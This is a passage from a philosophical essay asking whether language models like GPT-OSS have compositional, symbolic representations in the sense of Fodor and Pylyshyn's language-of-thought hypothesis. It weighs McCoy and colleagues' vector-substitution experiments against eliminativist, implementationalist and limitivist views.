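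The sign change is another possibility. It is a single instruction that works on every sentence of the same form without expanding anything. Lormand's argument might still be right about harder inferences, but we would have to examine those one at a time.

Lormand has a good reason for wanting a strict standard. If being systematic were enough for having a language of thought, the hypothesis couldn't explain why a thinker is systematic. In his example, Martin Davies's drinks machine, a token's shape determines whether the machine makes coffee or tea, and its colour determines whether the machine adds milk. The machine's four responses are systematic, but Lormand says the token has no syntax because its shape and colour aren't separate pieces of it. He doubts that thoughts could work this way, because nothing has enough independent properties to stand for all the words we know, and nothing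 can have the same property twice, as it would need to in order to represent "loves" twice in the thought that John loves Mary more than Sally loves Harry.

Lormand also mentions Wayne Davis's suggestion that the parts of a thought could be like sounds. If the sound of an oboe stands for John and the sound of a trumpet for Mary, both can fill the same room at once. Lormand agrees that a mind like this would be systematic without a language of thought, but he thinks activations can't combine in this way. Tensor products do combine this way, however, because each filler-role pair is spread over the same units and the pairs are added together. A large vector can hold a whole sentence this way, even when the same word fills two roles.

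By Aydede's standard, the findings about GPT-OSS are evidence for a language of thought, while by Lormand's, a single vector of this kind would be evidence for an alternative to one. But GPT-OSS keeps a separate vector for every word, and changing a word's own vector is usually enough to replace that word, so even Lormand could count these vectors as parts. The words' grammatical roles are spread over several vectors, which fits his standard less well.

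Aydede's standard fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasons better, because people's abilities don't show whether the parts of their thoughts lie side by side. But it makes the second half of the dilemma less threatening. If "classical" covers anything with recoverable parts that affect its processing, people who study networks can accept the label and keep discovering things Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't expect, including how a system could learn its symbols.

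### Eliminate, implement or approximate?

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three views of how symbols are related to networks. Eliminativists think we can drop symbols (not beliefs) from our theories of the mind. In 2010, for example, James McClelland and colleagues called symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading." Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by being one on the inside. In 1988, Smolensky proposed the third view, which McCoy and colleagues call limitivism. On this view, networks approach symbol systems in some limit, as the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … approaches 1, but real networks are only approximately symbolic.

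The three views lead us to expect different results if we replace a network's vectors with ideal ones that contain only fillers and roles.

| View | What should happen to the network's answers |
|---|---|
| Eliminativism | They should often get worse, because the symbols are only a rough description |
| Implementationalism | They should stay the same, apart from accidental errors |
| Limitivism | They should mostly stay the same, but the small differences between real and ideal vectors should sometimes matter |

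The results count against eliminativism, at least for the tasks that McCoy and colleagues chose. The researchers favour limitivism over implementationalism partly because their edits to GPT-OSS usually worked but sometimes failed. But an edit can also fail because the researchers guessed the wrong roles, so the failures alone don't show that the network only approximates a compositional structure.

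McCoy and colleagues' more direct evidence comes from the vectors for periods at the ends of complicated sentences. The network trained to reconstruct these sentences got 96% of them right from the formula's vectors, but only 71% from GPT-OSS's real ones. They infer that the real vectors have a symbolic structure plus noise, and that the formula's vectors have the structure without the noise.

This is a reasonable explanation of why the formula's vectors work so well, but it only weakly supports limitivism. What counts as noise depends on the task. Removing background music from a recording makes it easier to learn to transcribe the speech, but this doesn't show that the recording was an imperfect attempt to record speech alone. Similarly, a period's vector may contain information about the topic, or about what the next sentence is likely to say. This information would make it harder to list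 the words in order, but GPT-OSS could use it to predict the next word.

When McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's own vectors with ideal ones on the six tasks, its scores hardly changed, rather than rising by anything like 25 points. It had little room to improve on most of the tasks, but it had plenty on the problems about premises, and removing the supposed noise made little difference there either. Its mistakes on these problems may come from later steps in its reasoning. Even so, the result doesn't suggest that imprecise symbols limit its performance.

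These substitutions fit implementationalism fairly well. A computer chip can implement a program because its circuits keep small variations in voltage from affecting the result. The differences between GPT-OSS's real vectors and the ideal ones may be like those variations if they hardly affect its answers. But McCoy and colleagues suggest that the differences might help networks handle the less regular parts of language. If so, substituting ideal vectors should work less well on idioms and ambiguous words than it did on templates.

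The experiments also haven't tested whether networks approach a limit at which they would be fully symbolic. McCoy and colleagues leave open what would have to grow or shrink for a network to reach that limit, which could be the amount of training, the size of the network, the amount of noise or something else. A single comparison can't show a trend, but Pythia's developers published copies of their models from many stages of training, so researchers could measure whether the gap between real and ideal vectors narrows during training.

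### Words or things?

The symbols in a language of thought have to stand for something. When a person thinks that cats chase dogs, her inner word for cats stands for the animals. A filler in GPT-OSS might stand for the word "cats" instead. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that words are part of the world too, so a system that represents only words still has representations. It would have a language for thinking about text, but not about the things the text describes.

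The evidence from periods fits this more modest reading, since the vectors there resemble numbered lists of words. Millière and Buckner describe several arguments that language models can nevertheless refer to things. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, for example, argue that people can use a name like "Aristotle" to refer to a man they know almost nothing about, because they got the name from others in a chain that leads back to him. A language model gets its words from people, so its words might refer in the same way. But Millière and Buckner point out that learning to predict the next word doesn't obviously give a model's inner states the function of tracking cats. Experiments that replace one filler with another can't show which reading is right, because they would give the same results on either one.

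### From networks to people

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people's sentences already have subjects and objects. If a network's inner structure is copied from the structure of English, finding it shows only that English has structure, which we already knew. Followers of Vygotsky would also expect such copying. A system that learned from trillions of words gives no support to Fodor's claim that infants and apes can think in inner sentences without a public language.

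The small networks that copied or reversed lists are an exception. They were trained on 50,000 random strings of letters, which no one had written to express a thought, and they still learned to combine letters with positions. So a network doesn't need human sentences to develop such structure. But the networks couldn't do these tasks without keeping track of order, and we can't assume that an infant's tasks have similar requirements.

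These networks also didn't start out with symbols, so their success shows that a system can acquire symbolic structure by learning, though not that children do. Language models get far more language than any child hears, and McCoy and colleagues accept that a learner with a child's experience might need some built-in bias towards symbols. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that language models challenge the claim that nobody could learn syntax from data alone, but don't directly challenge the argument that children hear too little to learn it without innate help. Small models trained on a realistic amount of language could be more informative about how children learn.

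Networks might also weaken the case for symbols in human minds. Thomas Griffiths and colleagues argued in 2025 that some of the best evidence for these symbols was people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. Networks now do similar things without built-in symbols, so these abilities are weaker evidence than they used to be. Griffiths and colleagues still give symbols a role, because symbolic systems produced most of the data that the networks learn from.

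How much weaker the evidence becomes depends on whether the networks' internal states are structured. A network that could do all this with unstructured states would be a counterexample to Fodor and Pylyshyn's inference from abilities to structure. If McCoy and colleagues are right, the networks that succeed do have structured representations, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted. The findings would then not count against the inference, but only against the further assumption that someone has to build the structure in.

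McCoy and colleagues also see a reason for optimism about finding the same structure in brains. Language models predict some of the brain's responses to language, and their formula predicts the vectors of language models, so perhaps it would predict brain responses too. They acknowledge that this isn't a strong argument, partly because the brain studies used different sentences. Even with the same sentences, the formula and the brain could match different parts of the model. Suppose a model's state depends on two unrelated things, *x* and *y*. A formula that captures only *x* will match the model fairly well, and so will a brain area that tracks only *y*, but the formula and the brain area will have nothing in common. To find out whether people's brains combine fillers with roles, researchers will have to fit the formula to recordings of brain activity.
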